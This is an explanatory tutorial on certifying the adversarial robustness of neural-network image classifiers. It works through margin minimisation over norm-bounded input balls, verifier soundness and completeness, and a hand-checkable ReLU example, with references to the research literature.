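# Certifying neural network robustness by minimising the class margin over a norm-bounded input ball

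## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust around one input?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, and a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can make many of them switch to a wrong class, even when a person can't see the change. Robustness certification tries to rule out such changes by proof. Each certificate covers one input and proves that the network assigns every input within a stated distance of it to the correct class. The usual way to obtain a certificate is to look for the smallest lead that the correct class's score has over each rival's anywhere within that distance.

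### Networks and logits

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, becomes a vector of 784 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A feed-forward network passes this vector through a series of layers in one direction. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the standard definition, in which affine transformations alternate with nonlinear activations. An affine transformation computes each output by multiplying the incoming numbers by weights, summing the products and adding a constant. The activation then acts on each result separately.

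The most important activation function for certification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. Its outputs are a single affine function of its inputs as long as no ReLU's input changes sign, and a different affine function applies when one does.

The last layer has no ReLU after it. It outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 and can be read as probabilities. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the logits as the inputs to softmax. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so we can ignore it when we only need to know which class ranks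 first.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label they had chosen. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a misclassified image that was hard to distinguish from the original by eye. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after such changes.

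Such changes do far more damage than random noise. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which made them hard for people to read, and the network still classified 51% correctly. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy to zero. They concluded that adversarial examples sit in small pockets of the input space that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Correctly classifying a few thousand random neighbours of an image is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust around it.

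*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why small changes to an input can be enough to change its classification. Suppose that a score is the sum of n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, and that an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. If the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by ε·m·n, so the effect grows with the number of pixels. With ε = 0.1, m = 0.1 and 784 pixels, the score rises by 7.84. In the paper's experiment on a linear classifier that separates threes from sevens, this attack at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

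For a deep network, the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which is how fast the network's error measure rises as each pixel changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to change the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger image classifier, gave to a photograph. They changed each pixel by .007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

### The ball around an input

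Recent work describes the phenomenon in the same terms. For *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) an adversarial example is a natural-looking input at a very small distance from a real one. To prove anything, one has to fix how to measure that distance, and the usual choice is a p-norm. If the entries of v record how far each coordinate moves, then

‖v‖_p = (|v1|^p + … + |vn|^p)^(1/p).

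The 1-norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the 2-norm is the straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, the largest change dominates the sum, so the infinity norm is the size of that change. The p-norm ball of radius ε around an input x0 contains every input x with ‖x − x0‖_p ≤ ε.

For a network with two inputs, the ball for p = 1 is a diamond. Its corners lie directly above, below, left and right of the centre, because an attacker who changes one coordinate by the full ε cannot change the other. For p = 2 the ball is a disc. For the infinity norm it is an upright square with sides of length 2ε, because the attacker can change both coordinates by up to ε at once. At equal radius, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc fits inside the square. For example, the change (0.3, 0.4) has 1-norm 0.7, 2-norm 0.5 and infinity norm 0.4, so at radius 0.5 it lies outside the diamond,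 on the edge of the disc and inside the square.

These differences grow with the number of inputs. In 784 dimensions, a corner of the infinity-norm ball is 28 times as far from the centre, in straight-line distance, as the middle of a face. The smallest changes that fool a classifier also differ between norms. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) observe in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that for p = 1 these changes are concentrated on a few pixels, or in the extreme case on a single one. For p = 2 they are more spread out but still localised, and for the infinity norm they alter every pixel slightly. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three norms matches human perception exactly. For example, rotating a picture slightly doesn't change its content but may move it a long way in any p-norm.

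A classifier is robust around x0, for a given norm and radius, if it assigns every input in the ball to the correct class of x0. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) states this condition for the infinity norm. An adversarial example is any input in the ball that the network assigns to a different class. For images, pixel values must normally also stay between 0 and 1, which excludes any part of the ball that doesn't correspond to a real image.

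This is a local property of one input, one norm and one radius, so a proof for one photograph gives no information about the next. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with global robustness, which requires agreement between any two inputs within distance ε of each other, wherever they lie. No useful classifier could meet that requirement literally, because two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together. The global definition therefore lets the classifier abstain near its boundaries. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues against the habit of verifying balls one by one, because designers would prefer to know about every input that matters.

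Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate by itself shows only that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, not that it is the true class. A classifier that gave every input the same label would be certified everywhere and wrong most of the time. Checking that the prediction is correct requires getting the true label of x0 from another source, which is easy on a labelled test set and much harder once the system is in use.

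### Attacks and certificates

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. The most common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the ball and repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's error measure. If a step leaves the ball, PGD moves the point back to the ball's edge. Finding a misclassified input proves that the network is not robust on the ball, since anyone can run the network on that input and see the wrong label. If the search finds none, the ball may still contain one.

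A certificate is a proof that the ball contains no adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner contrast attacks and certificates by how they bound the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An attack that succeeds at distance 0.3 shows that this distance is at most 0.3, while a certificate at radius 0.2 shows that it is more than 0.2. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, and a failure to certify doesn't prove that it isn't.

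For several years, researchers judged defences almost entirely by testing them against attacks. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, was among the most promising defences and cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed three new attacks that found adversarial examples on distilled networks for 100% of the images they tried. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven of them appeared robust because their gradients were missing, random or numerically useless, which stalls a gradient-based search but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Attacks designed to work around this problem defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

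Defences against adversarial examples have kept failing even as testing has improved. In 2019, careless testing was still a fair explanation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) noted that most papers proposing defences were quickly shown to be incorrect, and it set out better practice. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence. Yet *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini et al., 2020) circumvented all thirteen defences it selected from leading conferences, using only techniques already in the literature. By 2025, later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025). *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle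 of proposal and defeat.

One defence that held up was adversarial training, in which developers train the network on adversarial examples generated during training. It kept 47% accuracy under attack in tests by Athalye and colleagues, who found no reason to dispute its claims. But this shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed to break it, and defensive distillation had looked better on such evidence before it was broken. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas the defender must show that no attack can work.

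The case for proving robustness is that the guarantee holds whatever method an attacker uses. Hein and Andriushchenko stressed this in 2017, when they presented what they described as the first formal guarantees for individual inputs. The guarantee would also hold against an accidental disturbance, like a faulty sensor.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network is robust within a given ball around an input. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), a verifier can return a proof of robustness, a concrete adversarial example, or an inconclusive result.

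A verifier is sound if it never certifies a ball that contains an adversarial example. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "inconclusive" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a certificate or an adversarial example. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) explain in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* why incomplete verifiers fail to certify some robust networks. These verifiers check a set that contains every output the network can produce on the ball, plus some it cannot. If a wrong class scores highest only in outputs the network cannot produce, the network is robust on the ball but the verifier cannot confirm it. Complete verifiers avoid this by using the exact set of outputs, but they can take so long that users set a time limit, which leaves some inputs undecided.

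Definitions of completeness vary slightly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it answers "true" for every input around which the network is robust. By this definition, an ordinary attack that answers "true" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete, because it cannot find one where none exists. It is not sound, because it also answers "true" when it misses an adversarial example that does exist. Defences that were later broken had largely been judged robust because attacks on them had failed.

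### A network small enough to check by hand

Two inputs, two ReLUs and four classes are enough to show every step of a certificate with pencil and paper. Take a network with inputs x1 and x2 whose hidden layer computes

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 − x2).

Let the input of interest be (1, 0.5). The sums inside the two ReLUs are 1.5 and 0.5, both positive, so h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 0.5. The four logits follow.

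| Class | Logit | Value at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | h1 + h2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.5·h2 | 0.75 |
| C | 2·h2 − 0.2 | 0.8 |
| D | h2 − 1.2 | −0.7 |

The network correctly predicts class A. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate of the input by up to 0.5. The infinity-norm ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 0.5) is the square in which x1 runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and x2 from 0 to 1.

At the lower right corner, (1.5, 0), both hidden values are 1.5. The logits are 3.0 for A, 2.25 for B, 2.8 for C and 0.3 for D. The prediction is still A, but its lead over C has shrunk from 1.2 to 0.2. This one-point attack failed, but it left infinitely many points in the square untested, and the network may assign some of them to B, C or D.

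## Why does a positive minimum margin rule out every adversarial example in the ball?

At the corner (1.5, 0) of the square, class A's score was still 0.2 higher than class C's. If A's smallest lead over C anywhere in the square is positive, the network never ranks C above A there. If A's smallest leads over B and D are also positive, the network is certified to choose A throughout the square.

### The margin

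Let f(x) be the vector of logits that the network outputs at input x. The margin for a target class t is the true class's logit minus t's logit. In vector form it is c·f(x), with

c = e_true − e_t,

where e_k has a 1 in the position of class k and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying c and f(x) entry by entry and adding up leaves only the true class's logit minus the target's. In the small network A is the true class, and each rival has its own c.

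| Target | c | Margin | At (1, 0.5) | At (1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, −1, 0, 0) | h1 − 0.5·h2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| C | (1, 0, −1, 0) | h1 − h2 + 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| D | (1, 0, 0, −1) | h1 + 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

To certify the input, a verifier has to show for each target that the minimum of c·f(x) over the ball is positive.

The margin is linear in the logits but not in the input. On the left edge of the square, where x1 = 0.5, the margin for C is 0.2 at x2 = 0, 1.2 at x2 = 0.5 and 1.7 at x2 = 1. A linear function would rise equally in both halves, but the margin rises more slowly in the upper half because x1 − x2 is negative there, so the second ReLU outputs zero. A deep network's margin can change slope in this way at very many places, which is why minimising it is difficult.

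Because the margin is linear in the logits and the last layer is affine, a verifier can subtract the target's weights from the true class's weights and treat the margin as the only output of a slightly altered network. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) sets up the problem this way, and the formulas in the table come from the same subtraction.

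The standard reference for this objective is *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018). The logit vectors that a ReLU network can output on the ball usually form a non-convex set, so Wong and Kolter enclose it in a larger convex set described by linear inequalities. Minimising c·f(x) over the larger set is then a linear program, which standard methods can solve.

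Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) already treated each wrong label separately in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. For each one, they looked for the nearest input with that label, then took the smallest of these distances. They minimised the distance subject to constraints comparing the logits, whereas Wong and Kolter fix the distance and minimise a difference of logits.

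Hein and Andriushchenko's 2017 guarantee comes closer. For each rival class, it divides the predicted class's lead at x0 by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink inside a p-norm ball. A lead of 3 that shrinks by at most 10 per unit of distance stays positive under every change smaller than 0.3. Their theorem requires a smooth classifier, and they worked out the bound for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer. Wong and Kolter contributed a bound on the margin in deep ReLU networks.

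### The proof

Let m_t be the smallest margin for target t on the ball. By the theorem, m_t is positive for every t exactly when the true class has a strictly higher logit than every other class at every input in the ball.

The margin always reaches its lowest value at some input in the ball, because the logits of a ReLU network vary continuously with the input and the ball is bounded and includes its edge.

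Suppose every m_t is positive. For any input x in the ball and any target t, the margin is at least m_t, so it is positive, and the true class's logit is higher than t's. This holds for every t, so the true class has the highest logit and the network predicts it. Since x could be any input in the ball, the ball contains no adversarial example.

Suppose m_t is negative for some t, and let x* be an input in the ball where the margin equals m_t. At x* the target's logit is higher than the true class's, so the network misclassifies x*, which makes it an adversarial example. Exact minimisation therefore yields either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example that anyone can check.

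The network might not assign x* to t, because a third class may score even higher. This doesn't affect the certificate, since an input assigned to any wrong class counts as an adversarial example. The ball includes its centre x0, so positive minima also prove that the network classifies x0 correctly.

The condition covers every target and every input, and a verifier may take the two in either order. It can compute the lead over the closest rival at each input and minimise that lead over the ball, or it can minimise the margin over the ball for each target and take the smallest result. Both procedures find the lowest margin among all pairs of an input and a target, and Salman and colleagues write the problem as a single minimum over such pairs. In *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) state the target-by-target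 version as a proposition that a network is robust if and only if it is robust against each target label. They call this straightforward but believed that nobody had stated it before.

Minimising the margin separately for each target class keeps c fixed during each minimisation, so the objective stays linear in the logits. The lead over the closest rival is not linear in the logits, because the closest rival can change from one input to the next. In the small network, the closest rival at the centre is C, but at (1, 1) the logits are 2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C, so B is closer. Checking only the class that ranks second at x0 is therefore not enough for a proof. Bastani and colleagues checked only that class for speed, which was reasonable because they wanted to estimate robustness, not certify it.

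### Ties

If the minimum is zero, the true class ties with another class somewhere in the ball. Published conditions differ on whether this counts as robust, and some papers are internally inconsistent on the point.

Wong and Kolter require positive minima in their main text, but their formal corollary uses "greater than or equal to zero", with a remark that all the values must be greater than zero. The remark can't be literally true, because the value comparing the true class with itself is always zero. Their appendix proof leaves that entry out, but they conclude from a margin of at least zero that the classifier cannot change its output, which ignores ties.

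Tjeng and colleagues leave a similar gap. They first require the true label's probability to exceed every other label's, which rules out ties. They then give a condition they describe as equivalent, but it counts an input as adversarial only if another label scores strictly higher, so a tied input passes this condition despite failing the first.

In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) give an input a label only if that label's score is strictly higher than all the others. Their solver, Reluplex, searches the ball for an input with a different label, and if none exists, they declare the network robust. An input whose highest scores are tied has no label, so the search does not count it as a counterexample.

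Wan and colleagues take the stricter view that a tie for the highest score is a failure of robustness, so they require the original label's logit to be strictly higher than the target's throughout the ball. Hein and Andriushchenko also count a tie as a changed decision.

Requiring a strictly positive minimum margin is safer than allowing zero, because a margin of zero means two classes tie. Suppose the attacker of the small network had a radius of 0.6 instead of 0.5. The larger square includes (1, −0.1), where h1 = 0.9 and h2 = 1.1, and A and C both score 2.0. Many software libraries resolve a tie by returning whichever class comes first in the list, so the prediction here would be A, or C if the developers had listed C before A. A certificate shouldn't depend on that order, and the strict condition ensures that it doesn't. It rules out certificates only for balls whose minimum is exactly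 zero.

### Bounds on the minimum

Most verifiers compute a lower bound on m_t rather than its exact value. If the bound is positive, m_t is positive too, and the proof still holds. If the bound is negative, m_t could still be positive, so we can't tell from the bound whether the ball is safe.

The margin at any input in the ball is at least m_t, so running the network on one input gives an upper bound on m_t. If this bound is negative, that input is an adversarial example. A positive bound does not rule out adversarial examples, because the margin may be negative at another input in the ball.

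| What the verifier has found | Conclusion about the ball |
|---|---|
| A positive lower bound for every target | Certified |
| A lower bound of zero or less for at least one target, and no adversarial example | Undecided |
| Positive margins at all tested inputs, and no lower bounds | Undecided |
| A negative margin for one target at one input | Not robust |

Enlarging the set over which the margin is minimised cannot raise the minimum, so Wong and Kolter's larger set gives lower bounds, which can support a certificate. Bastani and colleagues instead searched a smaller set, the region around x0 in which the network is linear. An adversarial example found there is real, but finding none does not rule out adversarial examples elsewhere in the ball.

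Some papers reverse the sign of the margin. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) maximises the rival class's logit minus the true class's, so an upper bound below zero certifies robustness by the same reasoning.

In the small network, a crude calculation rules out one of the three targets. Over the original square, x1 + x2 is at least 0.5 and x1 − x2 is at most 1.5, so h1 is at least 0.5 and h2 is at most 1.5. Substituting these limits into the margin formulas gives the lower bounds below, and evaluating the margins at the corner (1.5, 0) gives the upper bounds.

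| Target | Lower bound on the minimum | Upper bound on the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| B | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| D | 1.7 | 2.7 |

No input in the square can make D score higher than A. The other two targets remain undecided. Their lower bounds combine the smallest h1 with the largest h2. The first occurs only at (0.5, 0) and the second only at (1.5, 0), so no single input produces both. A better method might raise these bounds above zero, or an attack might find a negative margin.

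If the radius were 0.7, the point (1, −0.2) would be in the ball. A scores 2.0 there and C scores 2.2, so this one input would be enough to show that the network is not robust.

Tjeng and colleagues report results for an MNIST digit classifier trained with Wong and Kolter's method to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. PGD found misclassified inputs in the balls around 4.11% of the test images, while Wong and Kolter's lower bounds failed to certify 5.82%, which left 1.71% undecided. Tjeng and colleagues then ran a complete verifier and found that the balls around 4.38% of the images contained misclassified inputs. The undecided 1.71% therefore consisted of 0.27% for which PGD had missed an adversarial example and 1.44% around which the network was robust but the lower bound was too low to show it.

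### Why logits can stand in for probabilities

Adding the same number to every logit does not change any margin, because the number cancels in the subtraction. Equivalently, the entries of c sum to zero. The prediction depends only on the differences between logits.

The same cancellation links margins to softmax probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides the results by their sum. When one probability is divided by another, that sum drops out, which leaves

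p_true / p_t = e^(margin for t).

The true class is more probable than t exactly when the margin is positive. At (1, 0.5) the small network gives A a probability of about 60% and C about 18%, a ratio of about 3.3, which is e^1.2. A verifier could reach the same conclusion by minimising the difference between the probabilities, but it would have to handle the exponentials, and the objective would no longer be linear in the last layer's outputs.

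Training losses can depend on margins alone as well. As Hein and Andriushchenko point out, cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on differences between logits. In terms of margins it is

log(1 + Σ e^(−margin for t)),

where the sum runs over all targets. Wong and Kolter insert their lower bounds on the margins into the loss, which gives an upper limit on the loss anywhere in the ball, and they train the network to reduce that limit.

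Minimising each margin separately can make a loss that combines them too pessimistic. The worst input for class B may differ from the worst input for class C, so there may be no input at which all the margins are at their lowest. Certification doesn't have this problem, because a single negative margin is enough to make an input adversarial.

A larger positive minimum margin does not by itself mean that a network is more robust. Multiplying all the weights and biases in the last layer by 10 makes every margin ten times as large, but it changes no classifications, so the nearest adversarial example stays at the same distance.

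### The true label and the predicted label

So far c has contained the true class, which someone must supply. Many definitions instead use the class the network predicts at x0. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) requires only that the predicted class stay the same throughout the ball, as do Katz and colleagues, Wan and colleagues, and Salman and colleagues. *Verification of Neural Networks Local Differential Classification Privacy* (2023) defines robustness with respect to a given label, which can be the true class or the predicted one.

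The true-label and predicted-label versions are the same problem unless the network misclassifies x0. Suppose the correct class of the input (1, 0.5) were C. The margin of C over A would be −1.2 at the centre, so certification for the true label would fail immediately, but a verifier that used the predicted label might still certify the ball for the wrong class. Certified accuracy therefore has to use the true label.

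The predicted label is useful when a system is running and the correct label is unknown. Wong and Kolter propose certifying the prediction at each incoming input x and flagging x as suspect if certification fails. Suppose an attacker made x by changing a correctly classified input x' by at most ε. Then x' lies in the ball of radius ε around x. If the verifier certifies that ball, the network gives x and x' the same label, so the attacker has not changed the prediction. Every successful attack within the radius is therefore flagged, which Wong and Kolter describe as zero false negatives.

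The guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than ε, or inputs that the network would have misclassified anyway. The check can also produce false alarms, and their number depends heavily on the network's training. For an ordinarily trained MNIST classifier with a test error of 1.07%, Wong and Kolter's bounds certified no test image for its true label at a radius of 0.1. The check would therefore flag every digit the network classifies correctly, or almost 99% of the unaltered test set, which makes it useless as a detector. For their robustly trained network, the corresponding figures imply false alarms on at most 5.82% of unaltered digits.

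*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) proposes a related method, which screens inputs by the radius around each one within which the network is robust. It reports that this radius is much larger for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified ones, including adversarial examples. This is a statistical regularity, not a proof. Strong attacks usually look for the smallest change that works, so their results lie close to a class boundary. An attacker who knew about the screening could make a larger change and move the input further into the wrong class.

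## How is a margin minimised over a p-norm ball when it is linear in the input?

The crude lower bounds for B and C in the small network were too loose to settle those two targets. When the margin is linear in the input, a one-line formula gives its exact minimum over the ball. A deep network's margin isn't linear, but many verifiers replace it with a linear function that never exceeds it on the ball, and minimise that function with the same formula. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which works this way.

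### The formula

"Linear" here allows for a constant term, so the margin is w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each input coordinate. Every input in the ball has the form x0 + δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, and its margin is

w·x0 + b + w·δ.

The first two terms add up to the margin at the centre, which the attacker can't alter. The attacker can only try to make w·δ as low as possible, and the result is

minimum of w·x + b over the ball = w·x0 + b − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

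The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and 1/∞ counts as zero. The 2-norm is its own dual, and the 1-norm and the infinity norm are duals of each other.

To prove the formula, we have to show that the margin can't fall lower than this and that it does fall this low. Hölder's inequality states that |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q‖δ‖_p for any two vectors. Since ‖δ‖_p is at most ε, w·δ is at least −ε‖w‖_q for every change the attacker can make. If w is not zero and p lies strictly between 1 and infinity, the change with coordinates

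δ_i = −ε · sign(w_i) · (|w_i| / ‖w‖_q)^(q−1)

reaches this limit. Multiplying each δ_i by w_i and adding up gives −ε‖w‖_q. Because (q−1)p = q, the p-norm of δ is exactly ε, so the change stays within the ball. For the two extreme norms, the best change is easy to see directly.

| Ball | Largest drop in the margin | Change that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm | ε‖w‖_1 | Move every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight |
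| 2-norm | ε‖w‖_2 | Move a distance ε in the direction opposite to w |
| 1-norm | ε‖w‖_∞ | Move only the coordinate with the largest weight (ignoring signs), by the full ε |

The infinity-norm row is the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues described for a weighted sum of pixels.

The formula also covers an attacker with a different limit for each coordinate, which helps when the inputs have different units. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) rescales each coordinate by its own limit ε_i, so the drop in the margin becomes the q-norm of the vector of products ε_i·w_i.

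### The small network in three norms

Near (1, 0.5) both hidden units are active, so the margin of A over B is

(x1 + x2) − 0.5·(x1 − x2) = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2,

which is 1.25 at the centre. At ε = 0.25 it keeps this form throughout the infinity-norm ball, because x1 − x2 never drops below zero there. The 1-norm and 2-norm balls lie inside that square, so the formula is exact for all three.

| Ball of radius 0.25 | Dual norm of w = (0.5, 1.5) | Minimum margin over B | Minimising input |
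|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm | 2 | 0.75 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 2-norm | about 1.581 | about 0.855 | about (0.921, 0.263) |
| 1-norm | 1.5 | 0.875 | (1, 0.25) |

The margin over C is 2·x2 + 0.2, and its minimum is 0.7 in every norm. The margin over D is x1 + x2 + 1.2, and its minimum on the square is 2.2. All three minima are positive, which certifies the input at radius 0.25 in all three norms.

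The minimum over B is lowest for the infinity norm and highest for the 1-norm because the square contains the disc and the disc contains the diamond. The dual norms follow the same order, since ‖w‖_1 ≥ ‖w‖_2 ≥ ‖w‖_∞ for every w. The three norms are equal only when w has at most one non-zero entry, as it does for C.

The differences grow with the number of inputs. If a margin had 784 weights of equal size, the infinity-norm attacker could lower it 28 times as far as the 2-norm attacker and 784 times as far as the 1-norm attacker at the same radius. Certified radii in different norms are therefore not comparable. On an MNIST network with four layers and 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues certified average radii of about 1.88 in the 1-norm, 0.23 in the 2-norm and 0.01 in the infinity norm, against randomly chosen target classes.

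Combining certificates in two norms can certify a larger region. A linear margin that is positive at two inputs is positive everywhere on the straight line between them. If it is positive on a 1-norm ball and on an infinity-norm ball, it is also positive on their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) calculates how far this hull extends. The hull can contain a larger 2-norm ball than the two original balls do.

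### Inputs that must also be valid

The formula lets the attacker use every input in the ball, including some that aren't images. A background pixel in an MNIST digit has the value 0. If its weight is positive, the formula lowers it to −ε, which is below the smallest value a pixel can have.

This is easy to correct for the infinity norm, because the valid part of the ball is a box in which pixel i runs from max(0, x0_i − ε) to min(1, x0_i + ε). To minimise a linear function over any box, *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) sets each coordinate to its lower limit if its weight is positive and to its upper limit if its weight is negative.

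The 1-norm and 2-norm take a little more work. A 1-norm attacker uses the budget on the pixel with the largest weight, among those that can still move in the direction that lowers the margin, and turns to the next when that pixel reaches its limit. A 2-norm attacker moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, stopping at the pixel's limit, so the verifier has to search for the scaling factor that uses up the budget. Hein and Andriushchenko showed that such limits lead to simple convex problems for linear classifiers, as Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) note in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*.

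A verifier that ignores the limits is still sound, because it minimises over a larger set. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) uses this to save time, since bounds without the limits often have a closed form.

But such a verifier can fail to certify a robust network. Suppose both inputs of the small network were pixel values and the radius were 0.7. The adversarial input (1, −0.2) would be invalid, because x2 can't be negative. The valid part of the ball runs from 0.3 to 1 in x1 and from 0 to 1 in x2. Where x1 is at least x2, the margin over B is at least 0.15 and the margin over C is at least 0.2. Where x2 is larger, the second hidden unit outputs zero and both margins exceed 0.6. The margin over D is always at least 1.2. The network is therefore robust on every valid input in the ball, but a verifier that ignored the pixel limits could not certify it.

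### Searching for the largest radius

Often the question is how large the ball can be before certification fails. For a linear margin, setting the minimum to zero gives the answer:

ε = (w·x0 + b) / ‖w‖_q.

Croce and colleagues derive this as the distance from x0 to the hyperplane where the two classes have equal scores. The smallest such distance over all target classes is the radius within which no other class scores higher than the true one.

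For a deep network, w and b themselves depend on ε, because the linear function has to stay below the margin on the whole ball. Zhang and colleagues found no explicit expression for the resulting bound in terms of ε, so they search by bisection. The verifier tries a radius, then a larger one if the bound is positive and a smaller one if it isn't, until the largest radius that succeeded and the smallest that failed are close together. Ten halvings reduce an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the same search for the worst case, then replaces the worst case with random noise and reports radii up to about 75% larger, at a confidence of 99.99%. That guarantee doesn't cover a deliberate attack.

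Since a larger ball contains the smaller one, the true minimum margin can't rise as the ball grows. Once it reaches zero or less, it stays at or below zero, and bisection relies on this.

A computed bound may sometimes rise as ε grows. When a ReLU's input can take either sign on the ball, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by a line of slope 0 or 1, whichever fits more closely. A small increase in ε can switch this choice, so the bound could jump upwards. Bisection might then return a smaller radius than the largest one the verifier could certify. The returned radius is still valid, because a positive bound at that radius proves robustness throughout that ball, and therefore on every smaller ball, even any for which the verifier computed a negative bound.

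### GeoCert

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, which finds the exact radius for a ReLU network in any p-norm with p ≥ 1. GeoCert extends an idea that Croce and colleagues had applied to the region containing x0 in which the network is linear. This region has flat faces. If the nearest tie between classes is closer to x0 than the nearest face is, the distance to that tie is the exact radius. Otherwise, the distance to the face is a lower bound on the radius. Regions in ordinarily trained networks are usually too small to give a useful guarantee, so Croce and colleagues trained networks to have larger ones.

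GeoCert instead continues into the neighbouring regions. It keeps a list of the faces it has found, sorted by distance from x0, and repeatedly takes the nearest. If the predicted class changes at that face, the distance to the face is the radius. If not, GeoCert crosses the face and adds the faces of the next region to the list. Because it takes faces in order of distance, it can't miss a closer class boundary, and the distance it has reached so far is a lower bound on the radius. In the worst case the search takes exponential time.

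Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on small MNIST networks that tell ones from sevens. For a network with 70 hidden units, the average exact radius in the infinity norm was 0.191, while the fast incomplete method Fast-Lip could guarantee only 0.136. A mixed-integer programming verifier found the same exact values and was faster every time, by a factor of up to about six. On a network that neither method could finish in five minutes, GeoCert gave the higher lower bound in every example, such as 2.25 against 2.0. Part of that lead arose because the mixed-integer verifier tried only radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and could not certify a value in between.

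### Changing a few pixels by any amount

Some attackers change only a few pixels but may change those completely. Researchers measure such changes with the "0-norm", which counts the non-zero entries of δ. It isn't a true norm, because doubling δ leaves the count unchanged.

The set of images with at most k changed pixels is not convex. For k = 1, the set contains an image with only the first pixel changed and an image with only the second changed, but the image halfway between them has both pixels changed, so it lies outside the set. If the small network's inputs were pixels, the set for k = 1 would be two line segments that meet at (1, 0.5).

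Minimising a linear function over such a set is still easy. The verifier calculates how much changing each pixel alone could lower the function, then adds up the k largest reductions. For 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2, moving x1 to 0 lowers the value by 0.5 and moving x2 to 0 lowers it by 0.75. The minimum is therefore 0.5 for k = 1 and 0 for k = 2.

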